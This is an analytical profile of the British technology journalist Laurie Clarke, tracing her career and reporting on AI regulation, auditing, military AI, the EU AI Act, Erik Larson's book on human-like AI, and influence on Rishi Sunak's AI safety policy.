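# Laurie Clarke: technology journalist at Tech Monitor, the New Statesman and Politico Europe

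## Clarke's career from the technology trade press to Politico Europe

Laurie Clarke is a technology journalist based in Britain. Most of Clarke's articles are about what governments do, or fail to do, about large technology companies: competition cases, privacy law, the treatment of gig workers, and the rivalry between the United States and China. Clarke began covering artificial intelligence (AI) as another thing for governments to regulate. In 2023, Clarke joined Politico Europe, a political news outlet based in Brussels, and wrote about who was influencing the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister.

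The fullest chronology is *Laurie Clarke*, an entry in The Org, an online directory of companies and their staff. According to the entry, Clarke took a bachelor's degree in psychology at University College London (2012–2015) and a master's in media, communications and international journalism at the University of Glasgow (2015–2016). Clarke began freelance writing for Canvas8, a consumer-research company, in June 2015 and continued for four years alongside study and other work. In 2017 Clarke also worked as a marketing assistant at Castle Craig Hospital, an addiction clinic in Scotland.

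Clarke's first staff writing job, from April 2018 to June 2019, was at IDG, a publisher of trade titles for people who buy and run corporate computer systems. Clarke was then a staff writer at WIRED UK, the British edition of the technology magazine, from July 2019 to February 2020. Clarke worked at New Statesman Tech from February 2020 to December 2021, freelanced from January 2022 to May 2023, and then became a tech reporter at Politico Europe.

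Other publications support the middle of this sequence. The New Statesman and Tech Monitor both named Clarke as a member of staff, and the business publisher Raconteur listed Clarke as a freelancer. The Org is the only source for the dates at IDG and WIRED UK and the month of the move to Politico. Its entry is undated and cites no sources, so these dates are probable rather than certain.

### New Statesman Tech and Tech Monitor

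From late 2020, Clarke's byline appeared on New Statesman Tech and Tech Monitor, two sites that had the same owner.

New Statesman Tech, or NS Tech, was the older of the two. The New Statesman (2016), a British political weekly, announced the site's launch on 16 May 2016. The publisher, Progressive Media, intended it for readers in business and the public sector who had to keep up with the technology industry. The magazine had already created two spin-off sites in 2014, one about the coming general election and one about cities. NS Tech's first editor, Kirsty Styles, promised business news and "analysis of the ethics behind the technology", a phrase that also describes Clarke's later work fairly well.

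Tech Monitor grew out of Computer Business Review, a trade title that dated from 1993. In an undated notice to the old title's readers, Tech Monitor announced a test version of the new site and placed it in New Statesman Media Group alongside Investment Monitor, City Monitor and Energy Monitor, which were already running. An item that appears with Talking Biz News' *Nuttall departs Energy Monitor for New Statesman* gives Energy Monitor's planned launch date as 14 September. It omits the year, but 2020 fits the other evidence. Tech Monitor's test version therefore probably went live after the middle of September 2020. Clarke's oldest articles there are consistent with this. Of the first four listed in Tech Monitor's *All articles by Laurie Clarke*, two cover the competition case that the US Justice Department filed against Google in October 2020, and another covers Joe Biden's election victory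 the following month.

The first notice does not mention Clarke. A second, Tech Monitor's *We want you to be part of the journey*, introduced Pete Swabey, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, as editor-in-chief and announced that Clarke "joins us from our sister title NS Tech". Two of the other recruits had come from CIO.com, an IDG title, so Clarke was not the only one on the team with a background in that part of the trade press.

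The Org leaves this move out altogether and has Clarke at New Statesman Tech until the end of 2021. The likeliest explanation is that Clarke wrote for both. The New Statesman still described Clarke as a reporter at New Statesman Tech alongside an article about the Facebook whistleblower, who testified to the US Senate in October 2021, about a year after the Tech Monitor bylines began. (The description may of course have gone stale.)

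The group had commercial reasons to share its writers. Flashes and Flames, a newsletter on the media business, reported that New Statesman Media Group was privately owned by the entrepreneur Mike Danson and persistently lost money. Its 2019 revenue was £28 million, slightly down on the two previous years. The newsletter saw the Monitor titles as a clue to the group's direction. Press Gazette, which belonged to the same group and so was not an independent source, reported that the New Statesman had opened a business section to showcase the Monitor sites' work. In turn, an article Clarke wrote for Tech Monitor about lobbying in Washington drew on an analysis by the New Statesman's data team.

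The two titles had different readers. Tech Monitor wrote for chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computer systems, who wanted to know what a new law would require of them. The New Statesman's readers wanted politics and culture, and the nine articles on Clarke's author page there range more widely. One covered the environmental impact of data centres, another the polarised argument over how to handle the coronavirus pandemic, and a third the belief that a British firm, evidently Cambridge Analytica, had swung the Trump and Brexit votes. In *How do you solve a problem like Facebook?*, Clarke discussed the remedies that the whistleblower had urged on Congress, which, according to the line under the headline, would make Facebook stronger.

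### The Tech Monitor archive

Tech Monitor lists 64 articles under Clarke's name. The list gives no dates, but some can be inferred from the events the articles cover. The tenth newest, about Britain's Children's Code, a set of privacy rules for online services, describes enforcement as a week away, so it dates from late August 2021. By then Clarke had written some 55 articles for the site in about ten months, more than one a week. Nothing in the list is clearly from 2022, which is consistent with The Org's end date for the job.

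Sorted by headline and summary, with one subject for each article, the archive divides roughly as follows.

| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and company power | 14 | The US case against Google; European Union (EU) charges over Apple's App Store; lobbying in Washington |
| China and the geopolitics of technology | 14 | Technical standards; undersea cables; China's digital currency |
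| AI | 10 | European and British rules; military uses; tracking illegal fishing |
| Data and privacy | 8 | Data transfers between Britain, the EU and the US; children's data |
| Gig work and labour | 6 | Management by algorithm; a union at Google's parent company |
| Online safety | 2 | Britain's plans for regulating harmful content |
| Other | 10 | Taxes on technology companies; cloud computing in banks; state venture capital |

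Some articles fit more than one row. For example, a piece on the British competition watchdog's study of how algorithms harm consumers counts here as competition, but it would fit equally well under AI.

Clarke's articles on competition first covered Google, then governments that wanted to act before a company did damage. In late 2020 Clarke wrote for Tech Monitor about the EU's proposed Digital Markets Act, which set rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms other businesses cannot avoid using. In 2021 Clarke covered Britain's attempt to build its own competition regime outside the EU, and wrote for Tech Monitor about whether the US and the EU could work together on the same companies.

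Brexit also prompted much of Clarke's writing on data. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to an outside country only if it has judged that country's privacy protection "adequate", and Britain now needed such a judgement. Russ Shaw, founder of the industry network Tech London Advocates, told Tech Monitor that British businesses were completely unprepared for a refusal. Clarke returned to the question several times. One later article covered a European court's ruling that bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had been unlawful, and the odd possibility that the ruling might help Britain's case for adequacy.

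Clarke's articles on China were mostly about infrastructure and standards. She reported that China Mobile had pulled out of an undersea cable project with Facebook and Amazon after American officials raised fears of espionage, that Chinese companies had a head start in building Africa's internet, and that Beijing wanted a larger role in writing the technical standards for the next generation of equipment.

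Clarke's articles on gig work come closest to the later reporting on AI. Several concern algorithmic management, in which software takes over parts of a supervisor's job, such as assigning work or rating workers. Clarke reported for Tech Monitor on a finding by the United Nations' International Labour Organization that the practice eroded gig workers' rights and quality of life. Another article described a data trust that Uber drivers had set up to pool their records and compare their working conditions. Clarke later reported for Tech Monitor that the same techniques were spreading to other industries.

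This archive may not be a reliable guide to Clarke's own opinions. At least five of the 64 summaries explicitly attribute doubts about a policy to unnamed experts, including doubts about the EU's hopes of making more of its own computer chips. Other headlines pass judgement, but editors write the headlines at most publications.

### The turn to AI policy

None of the short biographies of Clarke explains how AI became a main subject, so what follows is an inference from the bylines. Eight of the ten AI articles at Tech Monitor are about rules, ethics or oversight, including several on the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The other two are the piece on fishing vessels and one about a book on human-like AI. Clarke seems to have come to AI through regulation, and to have examined who sets the rules for algorithms and whom those rules protect, as in the articles on app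 stores and data transfers.

The archive does not, however, show Clarke steadily specialising in AI. Three of the ten newest articles are about AI, but none of the previous ten are. The news may explain much of this pattern, since the EU's draft AI law leaked and was then officially published in April 2021, and a reporter covering regulation would have had to write about it regardless of personal interest. Clarke's psychology degree might suggest an older curiosity about minds and machines, but Clarke has not made that link in anything published at these titles.

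### Freelance work, 2022–2023

Clarke's best-documented freelance article on AI is "When AI can make art – what does it mean for creativity?", published in November 2022 by the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. Judging by its title, it is about art rather than regulation. Morgan (2023) cites it in *Can artificial intelligence create art, and what issues does this question raise?*, an entry for a school essay competition. The web address in the citation contains the date 12 November and the names of DALL-E and Midjourney, two systems that generate pictures from written descriptions. Morgan uses the article to support the claim that such systems learn from large collections of images and produce similar but not identical ones by diffusion, a process that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. The essay does not report what Clarke concluded about creativity.

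The Observer feature came out about two and a half weeks before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The feature and the Tech Monitor articles are evidence that Clarke took up AI before ChatGPT made it a common newspaper subject.

Clarke also freelanced on subjects other than AI. Raconteur's *Laurie Clarke* lists six articles, none of them about AI, judging by their titles. Three are about whether legislation is the best defence against ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays), whether virtual private networks have a future in the office, and what would become of Britain's struggling "buy now, pay later" lenders. The others cover fraud prevention at financial technology companies, the digitising of finance departments, and supply chains at brands hit by scandal. These subjects are closer to Clarke's trade journalism at IDG than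 to anything Clarke wrote for the Observer.

Laurie Clarke is not a rare name, but Raconteur's biography also links the art feature to the reporter from NS Tech, because it describes a UK-based technology journalist who has written for both the Observer and the New Statesman. Clarke may well have written for outlets other than the Observer and Raconteur in those sixteen or so months.

### Politico Europe and the present position

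Clarke's move to Politico Europe in May 2023 changed the audience more than the beat. Clarke had written about Brussels and Westminster since 2020, but for business executives who had to comply with the decisions made there. Politico Europe's readers work in or around government.

Clarke's position in 2026 is uncertain. Clarke may still be at Politico, since The Org gives the job no end date, but the latest date in its entry is the May 2023 start, and directories of this kind can go years without an update. Author biographies can also be out of date. Raconteur still described Clarke as a freelance on a page with a 2025 copyright line, about two years after the freelance period had ended according to The Org.

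## Clarke's early AI reporting: voluntary rules, binding law and human-like machines

Most of Clarke's AI reporting for Tech Monitor in 2021 concerned the difference between soft law and hard law. Soft law means guidelines, principles and standards that organisations adopt voluntarily and no court enforces. Hard law means binding legislation, with penalties for breaking it. The EU was still drafting the AI Act at the time, and nearly all the rules written specifically for AI were soft law.

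### Rules without enforcement

Clarke set out the distinction in "AI is mostly governed by 'soft law'. But that is set to change", which Tech Monitor ran in about September 2021. The main evidence in the article is a database from Arizona State University, whose researchers found 634 soft-law programmes for AI from the years 2001 to 2019. About 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a member of the team, told Clarke that about 70% disclosed no way of enforcing their own rules, and predicted that organisations would abandon any programme whose enforcement did not suit them. (Some of the 70% may have had internal checks that they never published.)

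Governments had created more than a third of the programmes, so companies were not writing all the rules themselves. Anna Jobin, a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, said soft law was attractive because it is quick to write, can cross borders and industries, and can be carried out in different ways. Angela Daly, a legal scholar at Strathclyde University, was more suspicious, saying that industry sometimes used ethics to appear active because a sector that seems unregulated invites regulation.

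Daly did not think every problem needed a new statute, because data protection, consumer and administrative law already applied to many uses of AI. Gutierrez cited studies of the United States in which about 88% of the legal gaps created by AI needed only a clarification or amendment, and about 12% needed a new law. An earlier Clarke article for Tech Monitor, "Algorithms: The age of self-regulation could be ending", described a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers. The photo-storage company Ever had secretly used customers' photos to build facial recognition software, and the commission ordered it to delete the resulting algorithms as well as the photos. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, welcomed the order as a deterrent but warned that any new regulation would be useless without a way to enforce it.

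The headline about soft law is stronger than the article's conclusion. Clarke expected the voluntary codes to feed into legislation because they had much in common. Jobin's survey of ethics guidelines had found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But Clarke concluded that hard law was "unlikely to subsume soft law for some time yet". Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen added a reason not to copy the codes wholesale. They agreed most about problems that engineers could fix, and neglected others such as job losses and the badly paid online piecework on which AI depends.

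### Audits without a standard

Even when no one enforces a voluntary code, a company can pay an outsider to check its software. Clarke examined this option in "AI auditing is the next big thing. But will it ensure ethical algorithms?", published in Tech Monitor in April 2021. The article raises the concern that an audit without an agreed standard may miss a problem or, worse, certify a harmful product.

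Mona Sloane, a sociologist at New York University, made this argument most forcefully. She argued that auditors had no shared definition of an audit, bias or harm, so whatever they did would set the precedent that regulators later adopted. Sloane pointed to a bill before New York City Council that required "bias audits" of hiring software without defining them. Clarke's main example was HireVue, a recruitment company whose software had analysed the faces of job candidates on video. HireVue presented an outside audit as clearing its tools of bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected that the auditors had examined only one narrow use of the technology.

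Emre Kazim, co-founder of the auditing company Holistic AI, defended the industry. Clients hired the company to check whether a system they planned to buy did what its seller claimed, which is useful even if nobody agrees on what "ethical" means. Kazim had a commercial interest in this answer, but also asked regulators to set clear, objective standards that auditors could use to pass or fail a system, a position close to Sloane's.

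A standard would still need a suitable measure of fairness. Brent Mittelstadt and fellow researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute had found that most mathematical tests of fairness clashed with EU discrimination law, because the tests treated the present state of society as a neutral starting point. For example, a hiring model that reproduces a company's past decisions equally accurately for men and women can pass some of these tests even if those decisions were unfair. Mittelstadt's group proposed a different measure, which Amazon built into its software for detecting bias. Sloane doubted that any measure would be enough, because removing bias from a program does not necessarily change the social situation in which people use it.

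The concern has lasted. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* supports audits as a flexible addition to regulation, and its title refers to the danger Sloane described.

### Military AI and the human in the loop

In early 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. That September it hosted an online meeting of more than 100 officials from 13 countries about the ethical use of military AI. Tech Monitor's *Can ethical commitments contain the risks of military AI?* reports that one of the meeting's organisers also hoped the allies would share data and algorithms, and that the group was eventually meant to become a coalition for AI-driven warfare.

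Clarke's sources disagreed about whether anyone would be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who had advised the Pentagon on AI ethics, described a proposal to make whoever approves a weapon legally liable for the harm it does. This would fit the existing chain of command. But the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had observed that nobody had faced legal action for drone strikes on hospitals, schools and wedding parties, so the threat of liability might not be very credible.

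The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, went much further than Danks in the other direction, claiming that America had a "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons because they might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* gives the commission's argument against a ban, which was that the United States and its allies would lose useful weapons, while Russia and China probably wouldn't keep any promise they made. Clarke noted that the commission's report mentioned China 351 times, and ended by warning that the race could provide "useful cover for sacrificing ethics to keep pace". Clarke didn't attribute this warning to an expert, so it is a better guide to the journalist's own view than most of the archive.

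Later work on Britain gives the warning some support, though for a slightly different reason. Sari and Evans found in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the Ministry of Defence had published detailed guidance on ethics but remarkably little on the law. Companies, which now drive much of the development of military AI, had no duty to make sure their products complied with the law of armed conflict.

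In September 2021 the British government was considering whether to remove a binding safeguard from civilian law. Article 22 of the data protection rules that Britain had inherited from the EU gave people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a mortgage, and a right to ask for a human review. Tech Monitor gave Clarke's article the headline "UK wants to remove the human from the loop in algorithmic decision making". This overstates the position, because the government had asked for evidence on whether to reform Article 22 or scrap it.

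A taskforce under the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith wanted to scrap human review, arguing that it made AI costly and impractical for routine work. Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals also argued for change, saying that human reviewers seldom overrule a machine because they may be blamed if they turn out to be wrong. If so, their review offers little protection.

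Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, replied that Article 22 covered so few decisions that abolishing it could do little for innovation, while a rejected borrower would lose the right to ask for a human review. Even techUK, the industry's trade body, said its members had not been calling for the change. Zuiderveen Borgesius seems to have had the stronger argument. Tene's point supports giving reviewers more independence, but it does not show that people are better off without them.

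Britain loosened the rules anyway, under a different government, when the Data Use and Access Bill became law in June 2025. Statewatch's *UK government wants to legalise automated police decision-making* reports that more than 30 organisations and experts objected to the bill, which would let the police make decisions by computer alone. In a briefing on the bill, techUK stressed the benefits of automated decisions and cited a government estimate that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

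### From the leaked draft to the AI Act

The draft of the AI Act that leaked in April 2021 would have banned some uses of AI, such as indiscriminate surveillance, and required "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, to be inspected before deployment. Fines would have reached €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Tech Monitor headlined Clarke's article "The EU's leaked AI regulation is ambitious but disappointingly vague". In the article, Clarke attributes "ambitious" to some readers of the draft and "disappointingly vague" to others.

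The barrister Robin Allen was among the admirers and expected a law as important as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Digital rights groups liked the idea of bans but not the exceptions. Sarah Chander, of the campaign group EDRi, said that a ban with a carve-out for public security was not really a ban. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another rights group, argued that better data could not fix software that infers gender from the shape of a face, because its premise is false, and that a certificate of quality might make it look legitimate. Sloane's objection to audits is the same, except that here a binding law would supply the certificate.

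The draft's definition of AI, a list of programming techniques, also drew criticism. Tomasz Zalewski, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, warned that the list would need constant updating, and Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, feared that companies would use it to escape the bans. Tene, by contrast, worried that the draft did little for European innovation, and said nobody had tested the idea of competing with America and China through regulation.

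Zuiderveen Borgesius told Clarke that the legislation would take at least two years, and it took more than three. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, without the list of techniques, and its bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. A week before that deadline, an amendment postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Stand-alone systems, including those that employers, schools and lenders use, now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices and toys, has until 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models and most of the Act's transparency rules kept their original dates. The amendment also added a ban on systems for making sexual images of children or realistic intimate images.

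The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards are one of the forms of soft law in Gutierrez's database, so the most demanding part of Europe's hard law was delayed partly because soft law wasn't ready. Clarke's cautious conclusion of 2021 has therefore proved more accurate than the headline above it, since hard law arrived but still depends on the kind of document it was supposed to replace.

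### Larson's argument about human-like AI

In about May 2021 Clarke wrote a different kind of AI article, "Forget the hype, we have no idea how to reach human-like artificial intelligence". It is about *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by Erik Larson, a computer scientist who had founded two AI companies with American defence funding. Larson's argument, as Clarke presented it for Tech Monitor, has three premises and a conclusion:

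1. Modern AI relies mostly on induction, which generalises from past cases.
2. Human-like intelligence also needs abduction, the leap from an observation to an explanation of it.
3. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
4. Existing methods will therefore not produce human-like AI, and nobody can say when a better method will appear.

Clarke illustrated induction with a turkey, an example the article credits to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though Russell wrote about a chicken. A farmer feeds the turkey at nine every morning, so it comes to expect food at that time, but on Christmas Eve the farmer cuts its throat. More feedings would have made the turkey more confident without making it safer, which is roughly why Larson thought more data would not solve AI's central problem.

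Older AI programs relied on deduction, in which a conclusion follows from given rules. Larson thought that computers could manage both deduction and induction, but not abduction. His example was Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the solar system when centuries of data seemed to fit the older model. Larson argued that Copernicus could not have derived the new model from the data, because astronomers had interpreted all of it through the old one.

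*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, traces the idea of abduction to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and makes clear that Larson did not limit it to geniuses. People use it whenever they work out what an ambiguous sentence means. In Larson's words, they "guess, out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", which hypotheses are plausible.

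Larson told Clarke that abduction depended on an understanding of causes, and that attempts to give machines this understanding were in their infancy. There was "no blueprint" for programming abduction. Larson argued that the field had not found a path to human-like AI and might soon stall, but did not say that such AI was impossible.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Clarke he partly disagreed with Larson. Larson had cited self-driving cars as a technology held back by the lack of general intelligence, but Togelius thought their future depended mostly on law, street design and public acceptance.

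### Larson's premises and the proofs of 2026

On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs by their AI models that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s, concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have many more terms, but the only difference is still the minus signs in the determinant.

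Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states Anthropic's result that the permanent of a grid with *n* rows takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any polynomial n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) outgrows k log n for any fixed k.

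The turkey's inductive reasoning is as unsafe as ever, but the comparison between the turkey and modern AI now looks wrong, since a model trained on existing work proved something that nobody had proved before. Larson's defenders could answer that a proof is a deduction, and that Larson always accepted that computers can do deduction. But that answer accounts only for checking a proof, not for finding one. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm that each step follows from the last. Lean does not choose the steps, so someone or something has to guess which of countless possible ideas are worth trying, and that is very close to Larson's own description of abduction.

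The proofs leave the second premise, that human-like intelligence needs abduction, intact, but they undermine the assumption that machines lack it. How badly they undermine it depends on how original their ideas were. Many experts had expected a solution to come through Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that applies advanced geometry to such problems. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of that geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had previously mastered.

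Other problems provide similar evidence. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Its three human authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports cases in which AI produced both the conjecture and the proof.

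Still, these examples do not clearly match what Copernicus did, which was to change the picture within which astronomers asked their questions. Valiant had already asked the question about the permanent, and the tools in Anthropic's proof build on human work. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier judged in August 2026 that AI had not yet developed conceptually new theories, but expected it to do so fairly soon. The proofs later that autumn weaken this judgement, though a surprising proof of an old conjecture is not a new theory.

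Larson's third premise is true in the sense that nobody has written down rules for having a good mathematical idea, but this no longer supports the argument. The companies trained models that produce such ideas anyway, and Schneier notes that nobody explicitly designed or planned these abilities. Larson assumed that people must understand a mental ability before they can build it into a machine, and the proofs are strong evidence against that.

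It is also hard to defend the forecast of a stall by saying that a new invention intervened. In the later essay *After AI*, Larson credits the "attention" mechanism, which lets a model relate all the words in a passage to one another, with making language models' answers impressively relevant. But GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the New Atlantis reviewer mentioned in 2021, already used attention.

No theorem can settle other parts of Larson's case. Mathematics has fixed rules and an exact test of success, like the board games that Larson considered a poor guide to intelligence, while a busy street has neither. Proving something about polynomials also doesn't require knowing what would happen if someone stepped into the road. The New Atlantis reviewer thought Larson had conceded too much by treating intelligence as a matter of logic at all, since it also includes reading a social situation and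 deciding how to live. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are only what the work leaves behind.

Driverless cars are better evidence than proofs of whether AI can handle a busy street. Larson told Clarke in 2021 that these cars had met obstacles their AI could not overcome. Driverless taxis have since begun commercial service in several American cities, so that claim was wrong, although driving through a city demonstrates only a small part of what Larson meant by common sense.

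## Clarke's Politico reporting on who influences British AI policy

Before writing about the people advising Rishi Sunak on AI, Clarke spent part of 2021 reporting on how technology companies tried to influence laws in Washington and Brussels. In all of this work, it is fairly easy to find out who met a politician but much harder to show that the meeting made a difference.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

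In February 2021, the New Statesman's *Revealed* (Swindells, 2021) analysed ten years of American lobbying records for 15 companies. Clarke's companion article for Tech Monitor, *Big Tech lobbying*, examined the bills those companies had tried to influence in 2020. They spent $96.3 million on lobbying that year, down slightly from $99 million in 2019. Facebook spent the most, at $19.7 million, followed by Amazon at $18.7 million.

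Some of the companies' motives were easy to guess. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lobbied hard on the annual defence bill, which included a ban on TikTok on government devices. But American companies have to disclose only which bills they lobby on, not which side they take or whom they meet. Jane Chung of the campaign group Public Citizen told Swindells that a company sometimes supports a bill that seems to go against its interests to help shape the text.

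Clarke described something similar in October 2021, in the New Statesman article about the Facebook whistleblower, Frances Haugen. Haugen wanted Congress to change Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so that social media companies would be liable for posts their algorithms promote. Facebook also wanted Congress to change the law. Clarke pointed out that Facebook could handle the extra work of complying, while its competitors might not be able to. Evan Greer, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought Facebook would much rather have Congress discuss Section 230 than pass a strong privacy law, which could destroy its business model. Clarke concluded that Haugen's proposals might strengthen the company. Critics later made a similar argument about AI companies that asked for regulation.

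Clarke and Swindells also co-wrote "Why the EU's new tech legislation could become the most lobbied in history", a New Statesman article about the Digital Markets Act and a companion law on online content. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft held 22 meetings about the two proposals with European Commission representatives in 2020, and Google held nine of them. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, told the New Statesman that lobbyists didn't sit in her office all day, but that there was one wherever she went. A leaked Google plan included persuading the US government to argue the company's case and getting a network of academics to repeat it.

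The plan seems to have failed. Tarrant and Cowen, in *The Limited Success of Big Tech Lobbying in the EU*, concluded that the companies had not managed to weaken the main parts of the Digital Markets Act. Policymakers in Brussels distrusted them, and few European businesses would vouch for them. Cowen is a lawyer who acts for the companies' opponents, and he and Tarrant called their poll of Brussels insiders unscientific. Still, the companies got a law they didn't want despite having far better access than their critics.

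### Sunak's turn to AI safety

Britain had chosen a light-touch policy on AI by 2022. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, explains that the government told existing regulators to supervise uses of AI in their own fields and avoided regulating the technology itself. After ChatGPT came out, some people began to doubt that this was enough.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak. They discussed existential risk, the risk that a technology destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that Britain would host in November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The government also refocused its AI taskforce on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur,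 to lead it.

A week before the summit, Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI to a "superintelligence", Heale reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023). But he did not propose a law. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, he still put innovation first.

### "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans"

Politico published Clarke's article under this headline on 14 September 2023, about seven weeks before the summit. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Clarke may not have chosen the word. The article's web address contains the words "effective altruism", the name of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members prioritise existential risk from AI.

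The best-known organisation to cite the article is probably the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry's power. It uses the article to support the claim that worries about existential risk have often drawn attention away from the harm AI companies already do, and from enforcing the laws that already apply to them. This is a broad claim to rest on one article about Britain, particularly as most of AI Now's argument concerns the United States. AI Now also quotes a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave in London during the summit. Harris called the existential threats profound but said that AI was already causing harms that "to many people, also feel existential".

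*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), published the following month by the British campaign group The Citizens, lists the article among the sources for its passages on Paul Christiano and Matt Clifford. Christiano, a safety researcher on the government's taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had close links to effective altruism. Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. The Citizens alleged that the taskforce was full of conflicts of interest. The version in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) is more careful, suggesting only that the taskforce "may" put private interests before public safety. Investments and old jobs are good reasons to ask questions, but The Citizens did not identify a decision that either man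 had influenced to benefit a backer or former employer.

Effective altruists disagreed about this kind of coverage. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on their online forum, is about another reporter's article on a foundation that paid for policy fellows in Washington. One participant accused Politico of a history of "bad-faith" coverage and linked to an earlier discussion of Clarke's article as proof. Another thought it entirely reasonable to ask about the foundation's investments and its connections to AI companies. A third told the others to stop complaining about journalists and explain their case to the public, because most of their writing about AI assumed that readers already agreed with them.

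Responses like these are an imperfect substitute for the article because they do not show whom Clarke interviewed, how much space the people called doomers were given to reply, or whether Clarke thought their influence was bad. Clarke's other Politico articles are even harder to trace through citations, so one much-quoted headline may give a lopsided picture of several years' reporting.

### Access, influence and harm

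People who cite the article tend to treat three separate claims as one: that people worried about existential risk had access to the government, that they changed its policy, and that the change was harmful. Someone could accept the first two and still think Sunak was right.

The many meetings and appointments are enough to prove access to government. Company heads discussed existential risk with Sunak in person, and researchers who shared the worry joined the taskforce. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

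Influence is harder to prove, because it depends on what Sunak would have done otherwise. The best evidence would be official minutes or testimony from civil servants. Sunak announced a summit within weeks of hearing the company heads argue for one, which suggests they influenced him. But a House of Lords committee had raised the idea in 2018, and Sunak had motives of his own. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, took the effort put into the event as a sign that Sunak was thinking partly about his legacy. The visitors probably influenced what the government worked on. They had much less effect on the law, since Britain passed no rules for the most advanced models, and by 2025 the Labour government had not introduced those it had promised.

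It is also unclear who "they" were. The Citizens wrote of the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism, but the two did not always want the same thing. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required the biggest AI developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, fought it, and Anthropic offered only hedged support. If companies had talked of catastrophe merely to obtain rules that suited them, this response would be strange. The AI Now Institute explains it more cynically, saying that the companies supported regulation only until there was a specific proposal. Either way, people who wanted binding safety rules and companies that wanted to avoid them should not count as one lobby.

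To show harm, a critic would need evidence that work on present problems suffered because of the attention to future ones. The best candidate is in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, which reports that the government dismissed eight experts shortly before the summit. They had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, so their dismissal was a loss of the kind of scrutiny Clarke's sources had asked for in 2021. It coincided with the turn to existential risk, but that doesn't prove the turn caused it, since a government that wanted light-touch regulation might have dismissed the board anyway.

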